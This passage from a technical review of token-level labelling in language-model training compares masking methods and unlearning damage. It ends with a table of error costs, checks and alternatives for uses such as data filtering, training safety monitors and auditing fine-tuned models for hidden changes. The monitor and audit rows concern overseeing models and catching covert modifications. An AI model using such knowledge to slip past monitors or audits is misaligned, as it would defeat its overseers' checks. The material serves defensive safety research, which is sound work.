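Rathi and Radford compared this approach to replacing the tokens with a placeholder, which removes them from the model's input. For their largest models, restoring the missing ability took about four times as much medical text after replacement as after exclusion. Replacement is therefore the stronger safeguard, but wrongly marking a word does more damage with replacement because the word also disappears from the context.

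False alarms do more harm when a developer wants a finished model to forget something, because training it to forget a passage can also damage its command of common words and facts. Wan and colleagues tried to limit the damage by making the model forget only the tokens on which two models disagreed. This helped, but most of the damage remained. On news articles, the model's score for knowledge it should have kept was 0.55 before forgetting. It fell to 0.17 when the model had to forget every token of the unwanted articles and to 0.20 when it had to forget only the selected tokens, even though both methods also trained on the articles to be kept.

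### Errors, checks and alternatives for each use

The table adds three uses from earlier sections: showing people which words are harmful, labelling tokens to train a monitor (as with FineHarm), and auditing a fine-tuned model (as with Diff Mining). Which error is worse can depend on the circumstances. For example, a developer with very little training data may lose more by removing harmless text than by missing some harmful text.

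| Use | Costlier error | Checks to require | Cheaper or better-tested alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting toxic comments | Missing an insult, because the rewrite will probably copy it | Human ratings of toxicity and meaning; harmless sentences with identity terms and dialect | A chat model prompted to paraphrase, with a check of the result |
| Filtering documents before training | Missing a dangerous document, if harmless text is plentiful | Labelled real documents; a small model trained on the filtered data | A word list, followed by a small trained classifier |
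| Filtering tokens before training | Missing the same dangerous term every time | Labelled tokens, with misses counted by term; a comparison with removing random tokens | A probe trained on sentence labels from a language model |
| Excluding tokens from fine-tuning | Missing tokens that teach unsafe behaviour | Safety and usefulness of the finished model, compared with excluding random tokens | None with better evidence for single tokens; removing whole examples is simpler but loses more useful text |
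| Making a model forget | Marking common words, which damages general ability | Tests of both the unwanted knowledge and the knowledge to keep | Simple models that predict each word from the few before it |
| Training a monitor | Marking the same harmless words every time, because the monitor learns the error | Human-marked tokens; false alarms on harmless replies | Sentence labels from a language model |
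| Showing people which words are harmful | Marking a harmless word, which may blame its author unfairly | Human-marked spans; removal tests with human judges; false alarms for each dialect and group | A word list for open insults, or a tagger trained on marked spans from the same site |
| Auditing a fine-tuned model | Missing a hidden change, because a false lead costs only time | Models with known changes, and models without them; several kinds of test text | Diff Mining, which counts boosted tokens over many contexts |
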